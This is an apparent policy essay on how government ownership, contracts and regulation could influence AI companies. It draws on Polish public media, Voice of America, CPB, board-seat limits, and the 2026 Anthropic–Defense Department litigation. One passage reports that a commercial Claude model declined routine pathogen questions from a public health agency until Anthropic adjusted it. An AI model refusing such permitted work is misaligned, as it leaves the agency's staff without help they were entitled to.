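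In December 2016 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament had wrongly excluded KRRiT from the appointment of TVP's leaders. Parliament never restored KRRiT's role, so the National Media Council kept choosing those leaders under a law that the tribunal had found defective.

PiS lost its majority in the October 2023 election. The new prime minister, Donald Tusk, could not easily change the media law, because President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, could veto any amendment. The culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, used the ordinary company code instead. A company's shareholders' meeting can usually replace its board, and TVP's only shareholder is the treasury, so a minister representing the treasury could make up the whole meeting. On 19 December Sienkiewicz dismissed TVP's president and replaced the supervisory board, which then appointed new managers. He did the same at Polish Radio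 and the Polish Press Agency, according to Wirtualnemedia.pl's *Zmiany władz TVP, Polskiego Radia i PAP. Prokuratura umorzyła część śledztwa* (2026).

The news channel TVP Info went off the air at 11:15 the next morning, and viewers saw a historical drama from another TVP channel instead. Half an hour later, the supervisory board's new chair arrived at headquarters, according to KRRiT's *Public media still in crisis after two years of liquidation*. FES, a German political foundation, reports that PiS members of parliament were among those who blocked the way. Duda then vetoed a bill that included money for public media. On 27 December Sienkiewicz put the three companies into liquidation, which let him appoint liquidators to run them, but TVP kept broadcasting.

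### What the courts decided

The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the takeover in January 2024, but the government disputed the tribunal's authority because PiS had chosen its judges. A Warsaw court had already refused to recognize TVP's new management, and on 22 January it also refused to accept the company's liquidation. Sienkiewicz said the liquidation would continue anyway, according to Brussels Signal's *Polish Government ignores court rebuttal of public-media takeover* (2024). Notes from Poland's *Court accepts government's move to put Polish Press Agency into liquidation* (2024) reported that another official of the same court approved the press agency's liquidation a week later.

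Later decisions have mostly favored the government. In April 2024 a court confirmed that TVP was in liquidation, according to Notes from Poland's *Court confirms Polish government's move to put state TV into liquidation* (2024). In December 2024 a Warsaw court found that the December 2023 resolutions had validly appointed TVP's authorities, though its judgment isn't final. On 17 November 2026, Warsaw prosecutors decided that Sienkiewicz had not exceeded his powers. They reasoned that parliament's failure to restore KRRiT's role had left a legal gap, which the minister could fill with company law. That decision isn't final either, and Polish prosecutors have long worked under the justice minister. The Warsaw prosecutors are still investigating whether interrupting TVP Info and two other channels cost TVP money.

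The company register still doesn't list the board that Sienkiewicz appointed. KRRiT treats the registered board as the lawful one and complains that TVP won't let that board's members see documents or enter the building. On 4 November 2026, KRRiT took TVP's plans for 2027 off its agenda because the people who had signed the board's resolution on the plans weren't in the register. TVP replies that the register only records appointments and doesn't make them valid, and that KRRiT approved its plans a year earlier in the same circumstances. Wirtualnemedia.pl's *TVP odpowiada KRRiT* (2026) describes the dispute.

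### Did the takeover restore TVP's independence?

The government said it had to act because PiS had turned public media into its mouthpiece. Tusk told reporters that PiS had treated these outlets "as their own property" for eight years, according to The Spokesman-Review. The legal argument is also reasonable, because the appointment system that Sienkiewicz bypassed was constitutionally defective. Waiting for a new law would have left PiS's managers in charge for as long as Duda refused to sign one.

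But the new managers owe their jobs to a minister, just as Kurski did in 2016. After the April 2024 ruling, Sienkiewicz posted that a steamroller doesn't discuss its route with the asphalt. KRRiT's *The Ongoing Sham Liquidation and Unresolved Problems* (2026) calls the liquidation a pretense because TVP is hiring staff and planning a new regional headquarters. TVP also depends on the government for most of its money. In the first half of 2026, the culture ministry gave it 900 million zlotys, and KRRiT passed on 123 million in regular licence-fee funding.

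KRRiT's January 2026 monitoring report on TVP's current affairs programs was titled "No editing, no procedure, no balance", according to Kaleta's *TVP S.A. broadcasts under scrutiny by the National Broadcasting Council* (2026). Most of KRRiT's members were appointed in the PiS years, so its verdict calls for some caution. TVP's own advisory program council was also critical, complaining in November 2026 that some managers weren't cooperating and telling them that they didn't run a party's television station, as Wirtualnemedia.pl's *Rada programowa TVP uderza w kierownictwo* (2026) reported.

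The takeover of TVP removed managers loyal to PiS and may have improved the news, but it left TVP's managers no better protected from its owner, so calling it a restoration of independence is too generous. The next government will control the same shares and can cite Sienkiewicz's use of them as a precedent.

The European Media Freedom Act, which came into full force in August 2025, is meant to prevent this kind of takeover. It requires EU countries to appoint the heads of public broadcasters through open procedures with criteria set in advance. Governments may dismiss them early only in exceptional cases, when they no longer meet the conditions for the job, and must give reasons that a court can review. IPI and MJRC's *Media Capture Monitoring Report* (2025) measures Poland against these standards.

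Poland's government drafted a law to comply with the European act. The draft would abolish the National Media Council, enlarge KRRiT from five members to nine and give public media at least 2.5 billion zlotys a year. It was still in a government committee in September 2026, and the finance ministry had objected to the cost, according to Wirtualnemedia.pl's *Ustawa medialna utknęła* (2026). An AI company with a government shareholder presumably wouldn't be a public broadcaster under the act, so its managers couldn't rely on the act's protections for public broadcasters.

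### The one-third rule on an AI company's board

A third of a seven-member board, rounded down, is two directors. The table applies the limit to three board sizes, assuming that the state-linked directors vote together, every director votes, and a proposal needs a majority of the whole board.

| Board size | Most state-linked directors | Other directors | Widest majority of the others that the state-linked directors can overcome | Chance that they pass a proposal if each of the others tosses a coin |
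|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 to 2 | 81% |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 4 to 2 | 89% |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 5 to 3 | 86% |

On a board of nine, the three state-linked directors need only two of the other six to win a vote. Suppose the board is choosing between two candidates for chief executive, one of whom would let officials influence what the company's models refuse. Four of the six independent directors could oppose that candidate and still lose. If the other eight directors voted at random, a lone government-appointed director would win 64% of votes. Real directors don't vote at random, and the six independent directors would always win if they voted together. But the limit protects a company least when its independent directors disagree, which is likely over a difficult question such as whether to release a model.

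Requiring a larger majority can make this worse. A company might require a three-quarters vote for any change to its model specification, to protect the rules from political pressure. On all three boards, the state-linked directors could then block every change on their own, including one that removed a bad refusal. With a two-thirds requirement, they would need one other director's vote.

The German definition would also miss some directors of an AI company who have ties to the government. An executive from a defense contractor holds no political office and so wouldn't count as state-linked, even if the contractor gets most of its income from the government. The rules on selection and committees would suit an AI company better. Anyone the government chose would count towards the limit, whatever their profession, and a three-person safety committee could include only one such director.

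Like the BBC's protections for its editor, a limit on state board members wouldn't last at a company where the government had enough votes to remove it. The Sanders bill would conflict with the limit from the start, because the government's commission could fill more than half of a company's board. A government with 5% of the shares could neither remove the limit nor fill that many seats, so the limit would be easiest to keep at companies where the government had little power.

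A golden share like the one at U.S. Steel avoids the limit because its veto doesn't depend on any director's vote. A government with such a veto over model releases could block a release even if every director were independent and supported it.

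## The firewalls at Voice of America and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting

Germany limits how many politicians may supervise a broadcaster. The United States has relied more on firewalls, which are laws that forbid the officials in charge, whom the president chooses, to interfere with the journalism. Voice of America (VOA) is a government news service for foreign audiences. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) was a nonprofit company that passed federal money to local radio and television stations. In 2020 a court stopped officials from interfering with particular stories at VOA. Neither firewall prevented the administration from shutting down most of VOA in 2025, or Congress from taking back CPB's money that year.

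### The law at Voice of America

VOA belongs to the U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM), which also oversees sister networks such as Radio Free Asia. *Turner v. U.S. Agency for Global Media* (Howell, 2020), a federal court opinion, traces the firewall to a 1973 law on two of those networks. Its current wording comes from the International Broadcasting Act of 1994, which requires the agency's head to "respect the professional independence and integrity" of its broadcasters.

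That duty is vague, and other parts of the act can conflict with it. News must be accurate and objective, but broadcasts must also be consistent with the broad aims of US foreign policy, and VOA must carry editorials that present the government's views. Officials who want different coverage and journalists who refuse to change it can therefore both cite the act.

The act originally also put a board between the president and the newsrooms. Its members were the secretary of state and eight presidential appointees, no more than four from one party. By 2016 critics in both parties thought the agency was badly run, so Congress gave the board's powers to a single chief executive appointed by the president and made the board advisory. The duty to respect the newsrooms' independence stayed in the law, but one person now held the powers it limited.

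The Broadcasting Board of Governors' *Firewall and Highest Standards of Professional Journalism* (2020) was meant to clarify what the firewall required in practice. Under this regulation, an official outside a newsroom who tried to direct, pressure or threaten its journalists broke the firewall. The outgoing board adopted it on 4 June, according to USAGM, and it took effect on 11 June. The Senate confirmed Michael Pack, President Trump's nominee for chief executive, on the day the board adopted it.

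### Michael Pack's investigations

Pack removed the heads of the networks on 17 June, nine days after taking office. He also reassigned VOA's standards editor, who taught staff about the firewall, and left the job vacant. In August he put the agency's general counsel, who had written the new regulation, on leave.

Pack's political appointees then investigated individual stories. VOA's Urdu service had posted a video of Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, speaking at a Muslim American group's event. An investigation of the video ended with an editor on leave and four contractors out of work. Nobody investigated VOA's Spanish service, which had posted a similar video of Trump. Officials also had journalists questioned about profiles of Melania Trump and Jill Biden that Howell describes as similar in length and tone. They compiled a 30-page dossier on VOA's White House bureau chief, who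 had organized a letter criticizing Pack.

Some journalists began to censor themselves. One at the Urdu service took down videos, including coverage of the protests after George Floyd's death, allegedly out of fear of punishment. A newsroom manager wrote that the news center was at least as worried about self-censorship as about bias. This account comes from the staff who sued Pack, but the government didn't dispute these facts for the purposes of the first ruling.

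On 26 October 2020, Pack repealed the firewall regulation, fifty minutes before the government filed its response in the lawsuit. He said the repeal would align the networks with US foreign policy, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Head of USAGM removes firewall regulation aimed to protect editorial independence* (2020). VOA replied that the firewall also rested on acts of Congress, which were still in force.

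### What the court stopped and what it allowed

On 20 November 2020, Chief Judge Beryl Howell ordered Pack and his aides, while the case continued, to stop taking personnel actions against individual journalists and editors, contacting them to influence content, and investigating their alleged lapses.

Howell based the order on the First Amendment rather than the firewall law. She thought the court probably had no power to hear the staff's claims under that law, because Congress has set up a separate system for federal employees' complaints about their jobs. In First Amendment cases, courts weigh a public employee's right to speak against the employer's needs. The firewall helped show that USAGM had no real need to investigate individual stories itself, since its own procedures left that to the networks.

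The case also depended on who sued. The five senior officials who first brought it were on leave and probably had no right to bring these claims in that court. Kelu Chao, VOA's program director, was still in her job. She first gave evidence under a pseudonym, then joined the lawsuit under her own name, and the court based its ruling on her claim. A firewall at an AI company should therefore give someone, such as employees or an outside body, a clear right to enforce it.

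Howell let Pack do several other things that the staff objected to. He could post government editorials on VOA's homepage, since the act requires VOA to carry them, and apply a conflict-of-interest policy much like those at private newspapers. He also kept control of spending. The staff argued that his budget freeze stopped journalists from covering stories, but Howell held that they have no First Amendment right to a particular level of funding.

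The agency appealed in December, according to D'Alesandro's (2021) case summary, *Turner v. U.S. Agency for Global Media*. Pack resigned in January 2021 at the request of the new president, Biden. Congress also strengthened the advisory board, so the agency now needs its approval to remove the head of a network.

### The shutdown of Voice of America

Shortly after returning to office in 2025, Trump dismissed six of the board's seven members, according to Michigan Public (2025). On 14 March he ordered USAGM to shrink to the legal minimum. The agency put more than 1,000 employees on leave, dismissed nearly 600 contractors and ended its grants to two sister networks, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025). AP's *Judge orders restoration of Voice of America* reports that the cuts sidelined 1,042 of VOA's 1,147 employees, or 91%.

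The administration openly disliked VOA's journalism. The day after the order, the White House published a list of stories that it said showed "leftist bias". Kari Lake, Trump's adviser at the agency, complained that with the firewall in place VOA could go rogue and "the President couldn't pick up the phone and stop them". Both statements appear in *Newhouse v. U.S. Agency for Global Media* (2026), a complaint by VOA journalists and press freedom groups. But the firewall gave the staff little basis for challenging the order, because an order to shrink an agency doesn't tell any journalist what to write.

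Legal challenges under other laws did better. In August 2025, Judge Royce Lamberth barred Lake from removing VOA's director, Michael Abramowitz, without the board's consent. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said the government's only defense on the merits was that this requirement unconstitutionally limited the president's power to remove officials. The appeals court unanimously upheld the ruling on 10 November 2026 (Hoyt, 2026, *Lake not allowed to fire VOA director and 'ignore' congressional statute*).

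Lamberth also ruled in March 2026 that Lake had run the agency unlawfully, which voided the layoffs she had ordered, according to Axios' *Judge rules Kari Lake's tenure leading USAGM was invalid* (2026). Ten days later he ordered VOA's staff back to work. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit suspended that part of his order on 31 March, pending the government's appeal (*Widakuswara v. Lake*, 2026). More than 1,000 employees therefore stayed on leave, AP (2026) reported.

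Abramowitz has won the right to direct VOA, but these victories have restored little of its output. VOA published in 49 languages before the shutdown and broadcast in only eight in October 2026, according to the *Timeline of the VOA shutdown* on the campaign site Save VOA. Its main English website restarted that month after nearly 19 months, but its English broadcasts had not resumed. Congress had given the agency $653 million for fiscal year 2026, and in September Lamberth was still trying to find out how much of it the agency had spent.

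The firewall may not have protected individual stories at what was left of VOA either. The *Newhouse* complaint alleges that officials banned VOA's Persian service from covering parts of the Iranian opposition. *Widakuswara v. Lake* (Pollard, 2026), a summary of the complaint, names the opposition leader Reza Pahlavi as one of the forbidden subjects. The journalists also allege that the Mandarin service had to publish White House talking points as news, almost word for word. No court has ruled on these claims, and the government has asked for them to be dismissed. If they are true, the cuts probably made it easier to interfere, because most of the staff who might have objected were at home.

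### How the Corporation for Public Broadcasting lost its money

Congress created CPB in 1967 as a private company that made no programs itself. The president appointed its nine directors for six-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than five could belong to one party. The Public Broadcasting Act bars every federal department, officer and employee from directing or controlling the content of public broadcasts.

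Kenneth Tomlinson, a Republican who chaired CPB's board, did interfere with programs. He hired a consultant to record the political leanings of guests on a public television program he considered too liberal. In November 2005, after Tomlinson had left the board, CPB's inspector general reported that he had broken the law by dealing directly with a creator of a new conservative program while CPB was negotiating over it. CPB therefore had a check on a director who favored a particular program, but it worked only afterwards, once members of Congress had asked for an investigation.

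CPB's other safeguard was advance funding. In 1972, President Nixon, who resented public television's political coverage, vetoed a two-year funding bill. Within a few years, Congress began approving CPB's money two years before it would receive it. A politician angered by a documentary could then normally cut only a budget two years away, by which time the anger might have passed.

In 2025 the government tried to control CPB in three ways. On 28 April, the White House emailed three of the five remaining directors to dismiss them. CPB sued, arguing that the president could appoint its directors but not remove them. A judge refused to issue an emergency order in June, but the three continued to act as directors, and the Justice Department sued them in July. On 1 May, Trump had also ordered CPB to stop funding the national networks NPR and PBS, which he accused of bias. CPB replied that it wasn't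 subject to his orders.

The third way worked in July, when Congress canceled CPB's $535 million for each of the next two fiscal years, about $1.1 billion in all. The Senate passed the measure by 51 votes to 48. Most spending bills need 60 votes there to end debate, but a 1974 law lets a simple majority approve a president's request to cancel money, so taking back CPB's money was easier than granting it. Congress had approved the second year's money only that March.

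CPB announced on 1 August that it would close. Most of its staff left at the end of September, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve the company. Advance funding had protected CPB from budget delays and from cuts in any one year's budget, but not from a congressional majority willing to cancel money CPB hadn't yet received.

### Which of these powers a shareholder would have

Both firewalls gave people inside the broadcasters a rule to cite against interference with a particular program, but neither covered a decision to end the funding or close the organization. VOA's director had separate protection against dismissal, and winning the appeal took about 20 months.

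Suppose the US government owned 5% of an AI company's ordinary shares, and the company was funded by its customers and private investors.

| What the government did to the broadcasters | With 5% of an AI company | As its customer or regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed staff about particular stories | Could press managers about particular answers | Could do the same, with a contract or license at stake |
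| Replaced the leadership | Could only tip a close vote | Could only apply pressure |
| Ended the funding | Could sell its shares | Could cancel its own contracts |
| Closed or shrank the body | Could not | Could delay releases or restrict sales where the law allows |

The shares would give the government much less power over a company's funding than it had over CPB's. OpenAI proposed to give its shares away, so there would be no federal payments to cancel. If the government bought shares, it couldn't take its money back because it disliked a model's answer. Selling a large stake quickly might lower the share price and make it harder for the company to raise money, but the company would keep operating. Payments spread over several years, like some of Intel's, would be riskier.

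The government would also have less power over the company's leadership, unless it held a golden share with a say over appointments or as many shares as the Sanders bill would give it. It could still make requests about particular answers, which is the kind of interference firewalls handle best. A shareholder agreement could forbid such requests and adopt the OECD's advice on recording and reporting them.

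The government's powers as a customer and regulator would be harder to restrain. It can use them without owning shares, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. If a firewall bound only the agency holding the shares, every other agency could still make the same request.

CPB's firewall is a better model for AI companies than VOA's because it covers every federal department and employee, while VOA's names only the secretary of state and the agency's chief executive. Even with the broader wording, officials could cancel a contract or hold up a release and give an unrelated reason. The company would then have to prove that the real reason was something its chatbot had written.

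## What US law lets the government demand as customer and as shareholder

In 2026 Anthropic sued, alleging that federal officials had punished it for its public statements. The government was a customer that wanted to change a contract. It did more damage to the company than most shareholders could, although it owned no shares and had nobody on the board.

### The contract terms in dispute

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and some have had special versions, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its ordinary one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal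 autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

These prohibitions applied to the customer and didn't make Claude refuse anything. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them, because it can't see what the department types into Claude Gov and can't alter the model or shut it down once the department has it. Training may also lead Claude Gov to decline some requests, but the negotiations were about the contract.

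The court record includes one problem with refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's prompts. Questions about pathogens are routine at a public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable there. The government later cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company, but the record contains no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the fix.

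The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Defense Department wanted to put Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to operate weapons without human control, and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

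The department didn't want a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could carry out, which is reasonable for a military that answers to elected officials. Its position is less reassuring on surveillance, because if Amodei was right about the law, much surveillance that Congress never considered would be lawful.

On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from federal work. Alternatively, he said, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as an essential supplier. Amodei refused on 26 February.

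### Two designations and two rulings

The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. One, section 3252, covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is worded more broadly.

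In court, the Justice Department claimed much less than Hegseth had. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists the department's concessions about section 3252, including that military contractors could still use Claude for other work. But more than a hundred corporate customers had already contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, which the company estimated could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

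Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures in March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. She found that Anthropic's public argument about military AI was protected speech, that this speech was a substantial reason for the measures, and that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking. Some of her best evidence came from a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who made the case for the designation. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

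The government also changed its technical argument. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no such access, the government argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the department tests each new version before using it.

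The government normally has more freedom to respond to a contractor's speech than to anyone else's, because it has to get its work done. Lin held that this extra freedom didn't apply because the government had acted as a sovereign and not just as a customer. A ban covering every agency and a boycott by private companies went well beyond ending a contract. She left the department free to buy its AI elsewhere.

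Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, objects that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells trucks to the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

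A month later, on 25 September, a different court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main passages. The act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the person needn't have a bad motive. Anthropic had no remote kill switch, but it shaped Claude's behavior by training each new version, and the department couldn't keep using an old version forever.

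The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech. But it found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Lin had rejected that explanation, mainly because of what officials had said at the time.

In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" alongside nearby verbs in the act, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it required deception. She thought the law didn't cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and becoming a security threat.

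The majority's reading of "manipulate" may matter more for refusals than the contract does. Every developer trains its models to decline some requests, and each new version may decline different ones. Under the majority's reading, a secretary could treat this ordinary training as a security risk at any company whose policies the department distrusted. The designation would apply only to federal purchasing, but the threat of being designated might change how a developer trains its models.

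On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, both the designation under the 2018 act and Lin's ruling against the other measures stand.

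Owning shares might not have helped the government here. With 5% of Anthropic, it would have lost money on its own designation of the company. A government-appointed director might have learned how far the company was prepared to go in the negotiations, though the other directors could have asked that person to leave the room. The department's leverage came from its budget and two procurement laws, neither of which required it to own shares.

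### What federal buyers ask about political bias

The government also sets purchasing rules for how models answer. Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

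One of the order's examples of bias is a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. That is a fair example, and a neutral test could catch it. But the order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models must not favor, and doesn't single out any conservative idea in the same way. A vendor reading it would know that the government was more likely to complain about a liberal slant than a conservative one.

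The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 on how agencies should apply the order. It relies mostly on disclosure. A vendor must normally provide:

- its acceptable use policy
- a summary of how it trained the model, the model's known risks and its scores on tests
- guidance for the people who will use the model
- a way for those users to report answers that break the two principles

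Agencies can ask for more where the use calls for it, including the system prompt, filters, bias test results and any changes a reseller has made. The order directs the budget office to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to hand over model weights. It also allows exceptions for national security systems. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the principles and didn't fix the problem, the vendor may have to pay to remove the model.

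As written, these demands are modest, and the disclosures would be useful to anyone worried about a hidden slant. Their weakness is that officials would judge neutrality without a pass mark like China's 95%, so an official who dislikes a model's answer about an election has wide discretion to call it ideological. A vendor can't easily predict that judgment and may simply make the model blander.

The order covers only what agencies buy. A developer could sell them a special version, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, and leave its public chatbot unchanged. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government can decide what its money pays for but can't use the money to control what recipients say outside the program. By the same reasoning, an agency could insist on a neutral assistant for its own staff but probably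 couldn't demand changes to the version everyone else uses. But maintaining two versions is expensive, so a company may choose to train one model that satisfies its most demanding customer.

The draft SAFE AI Act, under discussion in December 2026, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has a similar arrangement, with resident inspectors at power plants. An evaluator could test models before release without voting on the chief executive or owing the company a fiduciary duty that conflicts with the job. For a government that mainly wants to know whether a model is dangerous, an evaluator looks more useful than a director. Officials could still misuse evaluators by telling them to look for unwelcome political answers.

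### When a request becomes a threat

The First Amendment lets officials criticize a company and ask it to change its position, but they can't use the power of their office to coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech. The Supreme Court unanimously restated this limit in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024).

The National Rifle Association alleged that after a 2018 school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. Such an offer could apply pressure without mentioning speech. The Supreme Court held that the group could sue, because a reasonable person could take her words as a threat against Lloyd's meant to punish the group for its views. In such cases, judges consider the official's tone, whether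 the official has power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

Suppose the Commerce Department owns 5% of an AI lab, and an official there calls the lab to ask that its chatbot be less harsh about tariffs. A big investor might make the same call, and if the official only makes the request, it is probably lawful persuasion. If the official adds that the lab's export license is still under review, the call looks like coercion. The shares give the official an innocent reason to call, which makes the request alone harder to challenge. Nobody knows how a court would treat a threat to sell the shares or vote against the directors, because private investors make such threats all the time but the government isn't one.

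A golden share makes the threat easier to identify. The White House said publicly that it had blocked U.S. Steel's plan by threatening to use its veto. A similar statement about a chatbot's answers would be excellent evidence in a *Vullo* case. The government would reply that the company had agreed to the veto, but that reply is weaker for a veto over speech than for one over plant closures, because the government generally can't require people to give up a constitutional right to get an unrelated benefit.

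*Vullo* applies poorly to the Sanders bill because the ruling depends on the official and the private speaker being separate parties. If the government's commission chose most of the directors, they could order a change to the model specification without threatening anybody, and they would be unlikely to sue the government that put them on the board. A minority shareholder or a user who wanted to challenge the change would need a different legal argument.

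Even at a private company, these cases depend on someone willing to sue. Anthropic was willing, but most managers would rather change a system prompt than fight a customer or regulator they need. Users have a harder time suing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose posts social networks had removed blamed pressure from the Biden administration. The Supreme Court rejected their case because they couldn't show that officials, rather than the networks' own policies, had caused the removals or would cause more. A user who gets a vague answer from a chatbot would struggle even to show that the answer had changed.

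Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about what to show users as expression, which suggests that writing a model specification is too. But in May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. Anthropic avoided this question because it was defending Amodei's statements rather than Claude's.

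### When a company counts as part of the government

The First Amendment binds the government, so a private AI company can refuse to discuss any topic it chooses unless it counts as a state actor. The leading case on when a company is a state actor is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), about the passenger railroad Amtrak.

The artist Michael Lebron wanted to put a political display on a billboard in New York's Penn Station, and Amtrak rejected it because of its politics. Congress had declared in the law creating Amtrak that it was not a government agency, but the Supreme Court held that this declaration did not decide whether the First Amendment bound Amtrak. A corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government creates it by special law to further governmental objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

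It matters whether the government's control is permanent. The court distinguished Amtrak from Conrail, a freight railroad whose board the government had controlled only until the company repaid enough of its federal debt. In *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017), the D.C. Circuit applied the same idea to the mortgage company. A federal agency had taken complete control of Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, but the company didn't count as part of the government because the control was supposed to end.

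*Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck* (2019) limits another route to the same result. New York City had chosen a private nonprofit to run the public access channels on Manhattan's cable system. The nonprofit suspended two producers after airing their film, which criticized the nonprofit. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the nonprofit wasn't a state actor, because running such channels isn't something that only governments have traditionally done. Developing chatbots isn't either. Heavy regulation didn't make the nonprofit a state actor, and neither did a local official's power to appoint two of its 13 directors, an arrangement close to what a government seat at an AI lab might look like.

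Applied to an existing AI company, *Lebron*'s three conditions give these results:

| Condition | 5% stake | Golden share | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government created the company by special law | No | No | No, but a special law would give the government half of it |
| It did so to further governmental objectives | No | No, though the vetoes may serve some | Partly, since the fund's directors must advance five public goals |
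| It permanently appoints a majority of directors | No | No | Probably |

With a 5% government stake and a golden share, the company would fairly clearly remain a private actor, although a particular decision might still count as the government's. *Halleck* repeats an older rule that a private company can be a state actor when the government compels it to take a particular action. If an official used a veto to make a lab refuse questions about a protest, a user could argue that the refusal was government action, even though the rest of the specification was the company's own.

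The Sanders bill is the uncertain case. Founders set up OpenAI and Anthropic under ordinary state law, so a court that read *Lebron* literally would find that the companies aren't part of the government. But the bill would rewrite their ownership by act of Congress, give their new directors public goals, and stop the government's stake from ever falling below half. It would be odd if Congress could escape the Constitution by taking over a company when it couldn't do so by founding one. It's also uncertain whether the government would have a permanent board majority. The fund would usually have enough votes to elect one, but the bill doesn't guarantee it, and Anthropic's trust might prevent it. A court could reasonably rule either way, and might rule differently for different companies.

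### What a state-controlled lab could refuse

If a court treated an AI lab as part of the government, the lab might have to refuse less, because the government normally can't discriminate against lawful speech for its viewpoint. A chatbot that would write a speech praising a president's immigration policy but not one attacking it would clearly break this rule. Ordinary safety rules would be harder to judge. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a ban on registering disparaging trademarks was viewpoint discrimination, because giving offense is a viewpoint. A state-controlled lab whose model refused to write racist essays might lose on the same reasoning, while a private lab could still refuse.

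Most refusals would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. When Lebron's case went back to a lower court, he lost because Amtrak had kept all political advertising off that billboard, regardless of viewpoint. A lab could similarly have its model decline every request for campaign material, or for instructions on growing a pathogen, without favoring any viewpoint. Courts have also given public broadcasters some room to make editorial choices. In *Arkansas Educational Television Commission v. Forbes* (1998), a state-owned station could leave a minor candidate out of a debate because he had little support, but not because of his views.

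The lab could instead claim that its model's answers were the government's own speech. The First Amendment doesn't require the government to be neutral when it speaks for itself, so a health department can campaign against smoking without giving tobacco companies equal time. If a chatbot's answers fell under this rule, the lab could slant them and users would have no First Amendment objection. The same change in ownership could therefore either give users a right to viewpoint-neutral treatment or leave them with less protection than competition gives them now.

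Courts deciding such claims ask whether governments have traditionally spoken in this way, whether the public thinks the government is speaking, and how far the government controls the message. The first two factors weigh against treating a chatbot's answers as government speech. Few people who ask for a wedding toast believe that the government wrote it, and a model that drafts speeches for both sides of every argument isn't delivering a government message. Justice Samuel Alito rejected a similar claim about trademarks in *Matal*, writing that it would mean the government was "babbling prodigiously and incoherently". The claim would be stronger for a narrow subject on which officials had dictated the answer, such as the safety of a vaccine, but that is also where a user would most want protection from a slanted answer.

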